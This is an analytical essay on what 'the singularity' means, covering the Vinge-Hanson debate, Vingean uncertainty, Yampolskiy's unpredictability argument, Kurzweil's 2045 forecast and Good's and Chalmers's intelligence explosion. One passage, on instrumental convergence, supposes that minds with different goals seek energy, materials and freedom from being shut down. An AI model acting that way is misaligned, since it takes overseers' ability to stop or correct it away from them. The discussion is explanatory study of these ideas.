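Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the open discussion, asked what would follow from taking the comparison with lower animals seriously. Insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, but their instincts amount to a working model of the world, which Finney proposed to judge by its own standards. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living near people. Insects predict the human behavior that matters to them without understanding the rest, and Finney thought humans might do the same with posthumans.

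This is a good reply to the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because cockroaches are among the insects that survived alongside people. The Rocky Mountain locust once swarmed across the American West in the trillions. It died out around the start of the twentieth century, probably because settlers plowed the valleys where it laid its eggs, which its instincts could not have anticipated. Insects also had many generations to adapt to people. Their predictions work for familiar human behavior and fail when people do something new, which is the case that worried Vinge.

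Alexander Chislenko, who worked on software agents, argued that predictability depends on who is predicting. In every prediction, an observer estimates particular quantities a certain time ahead. Most people had never tried to understand what drives modern civilization, so he wrote that for them "this Singularity point has already arrived". People who were augmented or better informed would see further ahead. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon belongs to an observer, has no single point of entry and moves as the observer does. On the email list, Michael Lorrey concluded from this that nobody would ever reach the singularity.

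On this view, the date of the singularity depends on whose singularity it is. The same year could be unintelligible to a retired farmer and ordinary to the engineer who caused the change. This agrees with Hutter's later picture of outsiders who lose contact with a society of fast minds. But it is a problem for anyone who wants the loss of prediction to mark a turning point in history, because it is not new for some people to be unable to follow events.

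Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he still preferred the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, people's flexible minds had coped with earlier technological horizons, but he expected this change to be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Second, the word "horizon" implies that the same traveler arrives on the other side. Vinge compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. The child could be called an enhanced embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had traveled to a new place and found it intelligible. He also expected posthuman minds to merge and divide, which made it hard for him to picture "us" simply moving along to better things.

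### What Vinge kept and what Hanson wanted

Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists, progress will become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He also agreed with Peter McCluskey, another commenter, that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion of something becoming infinite.

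Vinge called "less understandable" the mild form of his claim and considered it very credible. His intuition still favored the strong form, "unknowable", but he wrote of Hanson's argument about general understanding, "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this."

He had even begun to find a less extreme possibility plausible. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman might be built the same way, and its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's but draw on vastly better unconscious processing. It would seem "a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'". People could talk with it and follow its reasons up to a point, as they can with a chess master who says that a move just felt right.

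Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyze the world after the singularity. Vinge didn't rebuke anyone, but he said he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the takeoff was soft, such speculation was "a matter of life and death".

On 7 September, Hanson wrote that it was hard to object much to the refined wording, and turned to the question of timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might become very hard to imagine, but Vinge thought this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took Vinge's reasoning to be that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking run faster. He objected that economic growth had accelerated enormously before the twentieth century while human brains ran at the same speed, and that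 computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in growth.

Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter. This reasonably answers the problem about computers, but it doesn't establish how fast progress would be once they did matter. In his original comment, Hanson had also used chip design to support his older objection that getting smarter gets harder. Computer tools had made engineers much more capable over the decades, yet chips had not improved any faster, because the design tasks had grown harder too.

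Other commenters expected the world outside the machine to slow progress. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a very fast mind would still have to wait for experimental results, raise money and work with slower people and institutions. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford believed that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would always prevent runaway growth. He also thought that those who advanced beyond the rest of humanity would still need it for their physical needs. Vinge thought it more plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure.

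Hanson never got the detailed defense of the timing he wanted. Yudkowsky thought Vinge's general idea was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model. When Hanson said he would settle for a consensus that Vinge hadn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis, Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and that someone else's analysis should count. He supplied one in *Singularity Analysis*, which grew out of the debate and ran well over the 1,500-word limit for comments. Hanson doubted that it could stand in for what Vinge meant.

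In a message Hanson forwarded on 16 September, Vinge sorted possible futures into no singularity (or none that anyone could recognize), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. One scenario was "probably a very 'gentle' take off", in which humanity and its machines gradually become a single superorganism. He recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought this had happened centuries ago. Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely scenario, followed by no singularity at all because people fail to manage the complexity of software.

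Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about when and how fast were not part of the concept. This was blunt but mostly fair. Vinge's two leading scenarios were an explosion and nothing happening, so his concept does little to narrow down the future. Still, his second point is definite enough that it would be false if superhuman minds appeared and people found their inventions as easy to follow as they had found the transistor.

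### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky eventually took a position between Vinge's wall and the belief that smarter minds are easy to predict. He pointed out that we can be unsure what a mind will do and still be confident about where its actions will lead. In chess, we can calculate both how uncertain we are about a player's moves and how confident we are about the game's outcome.

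The Elo system gives each chess player a rating. If the stronger player's rating is higher by D points, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player with a 400-point Elo advantage has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91 per game, and so should score about nine points over ten games. The expected score per game is 0.76 with a 200-point advantage and 0.99 with an 800-point advantage.

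If the weaker player can guess the stronger one's next move half the time, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion. Even with 90% accuracy, the chance is only about 1.5%. The weaker player can be quite sure of losing but has almost no chance of predicting all the moves that lead to the loss.

The entry on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material, calls this state "Vingean uncertainty". As a program becomes more capable, people grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final result. The entry distinguishes this from ordinary randomness with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down the probability you assign to each legal move. An imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both players'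 next moves, but you should expect to do far better against RandomBlue.

A surprising move should also change your expectations in opposite directions, depending on which player makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move you considered very unlikely, its search has probably found something you missed, and you should lower your estimate of your chances. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn one of the bad moves near the bottom of your list, and you can expect to win sooner.

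The list of probabilities is identical in the two cases, so the forecast of the result must come from knowing that Deep Blue picks its moves to win and is very good at this. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

### What the forecaster has to know

In chess, it is easy to know both a player's goal and its skill. The rules define winning, Deep Blue's programmers built it to win, and a rating summarizes how well a player has done against others. Predicting the winner requires knowing both. Someone who didn't know whether a grandmaster was trying to win or had taken a bribe to lose could not name the likely winner. Deep Blue's strength at chess was also no evidence that it could play poker, so it could not be used to predict the result of a poker game.

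A superhuman mind acting in the world would have no rule book or rating. Its makers might know what goal they had intended for it but not whether it was pursuing that goal. They might have seen it succeed at many tasks, but none that resembled running an economy.

Knowing the goals and abilities of superhuman minds is not always enough to predict the outcome. The Elo formula gives two players with equal ratings an expected score of one half each, however strong they are. Similarly, if several superhuman minds of similar ability wanted incompatible things, a person who fully understood their goals still could not predict which would prevail. The concept of Vingean uncertainty is most useful when one mind is far more capable than everything that opposes it.

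Arbital suggests a way to make predictions with less knowledge of the goal. Suppose people find a huge alien machine. Without knowing its purpose, they might recognize that its metal pipes are built to keep their shape and that its superconducting cables carry power efficiently, and they could infer that something intelligent designed it. The same reasoning works before a mind acts, because almost any large project goes better with more energy, more materials and nobody shutting it down. Minds with very different final goals will therefore tend to pursue similar intermediate aims, an idea called instrumental convergence. If it is right, a forecaster may be surer of a mind's intermediate aims than of its final goal.

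These forecasts are informative but coarse. Predicting that a superintelligence will acquire energy leaves open whether the energy will come from the Sahara or from a star with no inhabited planets, which is most of what matters to people. Nielsen had argued in 1998 that superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that humans don't use, and so have little reason to dominate humans. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data rates could be higher. He added that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in our part of the universe.

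A forecaster can also try to infer a mind's goal from its past behavior. If everything the mind has done has had one simple result, that result may be its goal, and it is sensible to predict more of the same. This works as long as the mind keeps the same goal and its new powers don't give it options it never had before. Even the first condition may not hold for the minds Vinge describes, which merge, split and change size, because such a mind may not have one lasting goal.

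### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even when they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

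At most, this proves that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Someone might still be able to predict nearly all of them, or the few that matter most. A beginner can often tell that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than random guessing and can predict overall results with some confidence.

It is also questionable whether someone who can predict a mind's decisions must be as smart as that mind. Someone can predict a program's decisions by running a copy on the same inputs, without being clever at all. Yampolskiy cites results in computer science according to which people cannot, in general, find out what a program will do without running it. Those results still allow prediction by running a copy, but nobody could supply the same inputs ahead of time for a mind that interacts with the whole world.

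His survey of the literature includes a physical counterpart to the chess example. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied simple grid-based computer models whose detailed behavior can't be worked out without running them step by step. They showed that the large-scale behavior of some of these models can be predicted without tracking the small-scale details.

The proof doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. A chess program that can only choose from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, and its programmers can be sure of that without predicting any of its moves. People might not be able to state and enforce an equivalent rule for a superintelligence, but that hard problem is different from predicting what the machine will do next.

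### Moves, outcome, timing and concepts

Much of the disagreement in 1998 came from using one word, "unpredictable", for four things that can come apart.

The moves are the particular actions a mind takes. The case for unpredictability is strongest for moves, in any setting too complicated for perfect play. This unpredictability also hinders planners least, since they seldom need to know every step.

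People can sometimes predict the outcome of a superhuman mind's actions without predicting the actions themselves, provided that they know the mind's goal and that nothing of comparable ability opposes it. Bostrom's objection about steering is about outcomes. To prefer public research to secret research, Vinge had to believe that it made a good result more likely, which is a modest prediction that doesn't require knowing what a superhuman mind would do on any given day.

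Predicting what will happen is also different from predicting when. The weaker chess player expects to lose but can't say on which move, and people near the bomb with the random trigger know what will happen but not when. Vinge, by contrast, gave a range of years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence but declined to say what it would do.

Finally, people may be unable to predict which concepts they would need to describe the result. Chess players know before a game that it will end in a win, a loss or a draw, but nobody has a complete list of the ways the future could turn out. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. A tenth-century scholar might have predicted that kings would find more terrible weapons, but he could not have predicted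 a peace that depended on two powers each being able to destroy the other by pressing a button, because he had no concept of a bomb, let alone a missile.

Hanson would say that someone could have explained it to the scholar, and he would probably be right. That answers the goldfish comparison, which implies that people could never understand, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who has to describe the future before there is anyone to explain it.

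## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns: a singularity with a date

Ray Kurzweil predicts the singularity for a single year, 2045, and describes life afterward at length, whereas Vinge gave a range of years and wrote little about what would follow. Kurzweil is an American inventor who built an early machine for reading print aloud to blind people and later became a principal researcher at Google. He concluded that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began modeling trends in electronics to forecast what would be available by the time a product was ready.

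In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil defined the singularity as technological change so fast and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined it as a future period when technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it transforms human life "irreversibly". Neither definition specifies an event that anyone could check. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* calls the second definition vaguer than the word's earlier meaning, the arrival of machine superintelligence.

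In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes the singularity as something closer to an event, in which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He had expected this merger all along. His account therefore also includes superhuman intelligence, but as a product of compounding change.

### Two feedbacks and a chain of technologies

According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, technology speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. Spending creates a second feedback loop, because people put more money into developing computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

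Kurzweil turned this into a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give ordinary exponential growth. For the second feedback, he adds spending that itself grows exponentially, at a rate n:

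dW/dt = k·e^(nt)·W, with the solution W = W₀·exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. Kurzweil's solution contains an error that leaves an exponent growing only with the square of time. A double exponential eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Kurzweil accepts this and calls "singularity" a metaphor.

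The first assumption matters a great deal because if power grew more slowly than knowledge, with each improvement harder to find than the last, the first feedback alone would give less than exponential growth. Hanson raised that possibility in the 1990s. Kurzweil thinks that if the assumption is wrong, power is more likely to grow faster than knowledge, since independent inventions multiply each other's effects.

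His evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys in year y:

log₁₀(cps) = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900, 2.5 billion a second in 2000 and 10¹⁶ a second in 2023.

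The machines on the chart used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil uses this succession to answer the objection that exponential growth always runs out. He agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and he expected Moore's Law to end by 2019. But he argues that engineers move to a new technology when the old one nears its limit, so the overall trend continues.

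Four successful handovers are some evidence for a fifth, but they don't guarantee that it will come on time. Kurzweil also cites an estimate by Seth Lloyd of MIT that physics would allow a kilogram of matter to perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That limit leaves enormous room for improvement, but it doesn't show how to achieve it.

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, probably made from carbon nanotubes, to take over in the 2010s. Nanotubes have not displaced silicon, which chip makers kept improving, partly by designing chips especially for AI. Computing kept getting cheaper, though more slowly than he had forecast. By his own figures, a dollar in about 2023 bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling every 16 months. The yearly doubling he described in *A singularity q + a* (2005) would have multiplied it about 260,000 times.

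### From cheap computing to human-level AI

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. By 2005 he thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, and he expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by 2020.

Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside during the 2020s. He predicted that researchers would have effective models of the whole brain by the middle of that decade and that machines would match human intelligence by 2029.

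Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought this far too optimistic. According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, he argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create an equivalent from scratch. He argued that none of these was likely by 2045. Understanding the brain, for example, would require scientific progress to accelerate massively.

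Allen's doubts about brain science have held up so far, since the scanning robots don't exist and nobody has a working model of a whole human brain. But AI advanced anyway, because engineers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text without first learning how the brain works. Kurzweil had mentioned a route like this in 2001, when he suggested that machines would learn to read by the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. That was a good guess, although he called reverse engineering the brain the most compelling scenario.

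### How the calculation gives 2045

Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from comparing the machine computing that people add each year with the capacity of all human brains. The steps are:

1. Ten billion people with 10¹⁶ cps each make 10²⁶ cps.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps.
3. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, and so will add 10²⁶ cps a year. This equals all human brainpower.
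4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps, so the same spending will add 10³⁵ cps a year, a billion times all human brainpower.

Kurzweil rejects the early 2030s as the date because machine computing would not yet amount to "a profound expansion of our intelligence". He chooses 2045 because he thinks the billionfold gain he expects by then would qualify. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that he gives no reason for choosing a billion instead of a thousand or a trillion. It adds that a billion might make sense as an upper limit, by which something disruptive should already have happened. Even doubling the world's thinking capacity in a single year would probably change human life a great deal.

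The choice of threshold hardly affects the date. If "the early 2030s" means 2031, Kurzweil's curve rises a billionfold in 14 years, or tenfold every 19 months. Making the threshold ten times lower or higher would therefore move the singularity only to 2043 or 2047. Kurzweil regards this kind of stability as a strength, since even large errors about the brain change his dates by only a few years. But the precision of "2045" comes from the steepness of the assumed curve, so it isn't evidence that a billion is the right number.

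The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate. Step 4 requires the computing that $1,000 buys to double every five or six months from the early 2030s, about three times as fast as it did between 2005 and 2023. Honigmann, reviewing the 2024 book, puts the 2005 level at 12 million cps per dollar. Growth by a factor of 11,200 brings that to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ cps for $1,000 in about 2023, when Kurzweil had expected at least 10¹⁶. Honigmann's figure for the present is lower still, at 48 billion cps per dollar, or 4.8 × 10¹³ for $1,000.

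The table compares Kurzweil's curve with a continuation of the 2005–2023 trend. Both columns of dates keep spending at $1 trillion a year.

| Computing added each year, relative to all human brains | Kurzweil's 2005 figures | Trend of 2005–2023 continued |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2031 | 2036 |
| 1 million times | 2040 | 2062 |
| 100 million times | 2043 | 2071 |
| 1 billion times | 2045 | 2076 |
| 10 billion times | 2047 | 2080 |

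Higher spending would bring the later dates forward, but only by about four and a half years for every tenfold increase. The billionfold threshold is roughly three decades behind Kurzweil's schedule, based on his own price data.

Kurzweil has also lowered the threshold. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports that in 2017 he was still predicting a billionfold gain in intelligence by 2045. By 2024 he was predicting a millionfold gain by the same year, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. On the 2005 curve, a goal a thousand times lower should have moved the date from 2045 to about 2040.

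### The knee and the milestones

A similar problem affects Kurzweil's 2005 claim that technology was beginning to reach "the knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, only an apparent bend whose position depends on how the axes are scaled.

Kurzweil's parable of a lake suggests a reply. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of the water, and the owner goes on vacation. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The pads' growth rate never changed, but the lake has a fixed size, so there was a time when they began to matter. Technology can have a knee in this sense if there is something to measure it against, such as the capacity of human brains. The knee's position then depends on what we measure against, as the date of the singularity does.

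Kurzweil also traces the acceleration back to the origin of life. He argues that the first cells took billions of years to develop, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and the World Wide Web spread within a few years. In his plot of such milestones, the time from each one to the next shrinks steadily toward the present.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who compiled milestone lists that Kurzweil used, objected that the pattern depends on who picks the milestones. If a historian chooses ten events from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, ten from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and ten from between 10 and 100 years ago, the gaps between them will shrink toward the present whatever happened in history. A historian who did the same in 1900 would have concluded that change was about to become infinitely fast.

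Kurzweil countered that 15 lists from different sources showed the same trend. Their agreement rules out one compiler's whims as the explanation, but not a bias that all the compilers share. Everyone who makes such a list lives at the end of the period it covers and remembers recent events best. The computing chart is better evidence, because speeds and prices don't depend on anyone's sense of what was important.

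### Quiggin and the price of computing

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, the rest of life may not change as fast. In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) noted that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

Quiggin saw two possible results of a thousandfold fall in the cost of computing. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things for almost nothing, in which case their contribution to economic growth would fade. Or digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, and each would then improve at the speed of computing. He estimated that the rate of technical progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. A few years of that across the economy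 would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it was not Kurzweil's singularity.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, total spending on computing is proportional to

P^(1 − ε)

where P is the price. After ten halvings of the price, spending is four times as high if ε is 1.2 but only a quarter as high if ε is 0.8. Computing keeps a steady share of the economy only if ε is very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

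He suggested one reason it might stay there. In weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much computing as the last, so even an exponential fall in the cost of computing produces only steady improvement. Vinge's half-joking law about software describes the same relationship.

Kurzweil answers that everything important will eventually become an information technology. Desktop machines would assemble almost any product from cheap raw materials, so manufacturing would improve as fast as computing. He expected this in the 2020s, and it hasn't happened. AI that could do most human work would have the same effect, and Quiggin concedes that superintelligent agents would take over the economy.

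Quiggin has since republished the review twice. The first time, in October 2026, he titled it *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The comparison with fusion doesn't fit Kurzweil's prediction, because his date has not receded. It was 40 years away in 2005, and Orf (2026) still uses the same date in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years").

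The second republication, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), came out in late November. Quiggin thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but he wrote that "no one can tell for sure". He identifies a quantity that a chart of computing prices leaves out and that could decide whether most people notice a singularity at all, though his argument doesn't show that Kurzweil is wrong.

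### Kurzweil's track record

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in a 1999 book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% success rate that his admirers often cite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates of his accuracy were much lower.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, organized one such assessment in 2013. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. Of the 531 ratings, 43% were "true" or "weakly true" and 43% were "false" or "weakly false", with the rest undecided. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, more than half of the ratings were "false", not counting "weakly false".

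Much of the disagreement is probably about how generously to read a prediction. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 glasses and contact lenses would write images onto the retina, and that everyone would have very fast wireless internet at all times. Hardly anyone had such glasses in 2009, and mobile internet was spreading quickly but was neither universal nor very fast. Graders could mark both predictions wrong or give him credit for the direction of change, depending on how strict they are.

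Kurzweil's predictions have been most accurate for computing. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in late 2011. His predictions about medicine have been less accurate. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years. Highly effective weight-loss drugs became widely available only in the 2020s, and they work largely by reducing appetite.

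Kurzweil's most important prediction, human-level AI by 2029, has a deadline three years away. Whether it comes true depends on which version is meant. He has bet that by then a computer will pass the Turing test, which means convincing judges in typed conversation that it is human. The rules call for two-hour interviews, far longer than in most such tests, but current AI is so fluent that he looks likely to win. He has also said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". No system meets that standard in December 2026, if only because robots are still clumsy at much ordinary physical work.

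Even so, a date that many critics once dismissed now looks reasonable for intellectual work. This is a success for Kurzweil, but it only partly supports his method. He based the date on the price of hardware and the progress of brain science, and both fell behind his schedule. Developers made up the difference with better training methods and much more spending on computing, which is consistent with his second feedback.

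### Life beyond the date

Kurzweil can put a date on the singularity because he assumes that the curve continues through it. For Vinge, the singularity is the point where existing models stop working, but Kurzweil uses his model to make predictions beyond it. In 2001 he calculated that one cent would buy the computing power of the whole human race by about 2059.

When Kurzweil finished his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to look beyond the arrival of machines smarter than people. He later decided that human powers of abstraction were enough to reason about the singularity, just as physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one.

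Kurzweil also described a civilization that spends most of its time in virtual reality, controls aging and death, and does most of its thinking outside biological brains. He insists that it will still be human. He predicts that the superhuman minds will appear as "transcendent servants" to people who refuse enhancement, and will meet those people's needs with a trivial share of their own intellectual power.

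None of this follows from the curve, which projects how much computing people will be able to buy but not what anyone will do with it. Whether superhuman minds act as servants depends on their goals, which a chart of prices doesn't show. Kurzweil instead assumes that these minds will be people who have merged with their machines, or will at least continue human civilization.

Kurzweil told an interviewer in 2024 that "we can't anticipate" what machines thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain will do, the NZ Herald reported. This is close to Vinge's position. Kurzweil still expects people to cope, because he thinks they will enhance their own minds quickly enough to keep up.

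## The intelligence explosion: a definition by mechanism

Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on a feedback loop in which technology improves the means of making more technology. In a third definition, older than either of theirs, the singularity is the loop itself, in the form of machines that design better machines.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in a single paragraph. Good, the statistician whom Vinge quoted in 1993, had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. His reasoning has five steps:

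1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people ever need to make.

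The first three steps are hard to dispute. If people built the first such machine and it designs better than they do, it should be able to design a machine better than any they could build, including itself. The fourth step is doubtful, despite the word "unquestionably", because the first three establish only that one better machine is possible, not how much better it would be, how long the work would take, or whether the next improvement would be as large.

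Good's first step also assumes a more capable machine than the loop requires. A machine that designed machines better than any person could start an explosion even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

None of the five steps is about what people can foresee, so an intelligence explosion would still be one if somebody foresaw all its consequences. Good did ask of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", and in another passage, which appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". His argument doesn't depend on either remark.

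Good considered it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this is little evidence about the loop, which starts only once the machine exists. He was more accurate about the machine's design, which he expected to include "vast artificial neural circuitry".

Later writers often quote the paragraph without its ending, where Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the paragraph in full. Without that condition, the fifth step sounds like a promise that machines will take care of everything.

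### Three schools and nine definitions

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for Good's loop as well as for Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas, often in the same breath. Yudkowsky complained about the resulting "Singularity paste" in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2007). He separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim:

- **Accelerating change**, which he associated with Kurzweil. The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.
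- **Event horizon**, Vinge's school. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. The strong claim, based on the chess argument, is that this future is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours could make themselves smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far past the human level before physical limits stop it.

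The core claims support one another. As technology accelerates, tools for improving minds arrive sooner, and better minds accelerate technology further. A world run by such minds would probably be strange.

The strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky showed with the example of someone who projects Moore's law to 2099. Suppose machines match human researchers in 2029 and computing power keeps doubling every two years. By 2099 it will have doubled 35 times, making it about 34 billion times greater. A believer in the strong explosion claim has to reject the date. If the machines design the chips and speed up as in the halving series, all 35 doublings fit into four years, and the 2099 level would arrive by 2033, physics permitting. A believer in the strong event-horizon claim has to reject the whole forecast, because unpredictable minds would be deciding whether to make chips at all.

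The ideas of an intelligence explosion and an event horizon also conflict. Forecasting an explosion means predicting that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves, which nobody could know if their behavior were absolutely unpredictable.

Three years later, Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* listed nine meanings: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a shift to a new form of organization, a crisis brought on by complexity, the inflection point where growth starts to slow, and infinite progress. He added that writers differed over whether the singularity would be local or global, and fast or slow.

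Sandberg's list is less tidy than Yudkowsky's, but it usefully separates the intelligence explosion from the emergence of superintelligence. Bostrom's three-way split in 1998 included superhuman minds but no feedback loop that produces them.

Sandberg found many equations for accelerating economies and technologies, but "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur" (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). Half a century after Good's talks on the subject, hardly anyone had worked out the fourth step.

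### From AI to AI++

Chalmers considered Good's loop the core sense of "singularity", whether or not anything becomes infinite, and rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which part was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises were:

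1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, within decades.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on building AI by a method that people can extend, such as a learning algorithm, which they can usually improve. Ordinary reproduction doesn't qualify because, although it creates human-level intelligence, getting better at it won't produce geniuses.

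The third premise is Good's fourth step, and Chalmers based it on his proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent designer can create proportionally more intelligent machines. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

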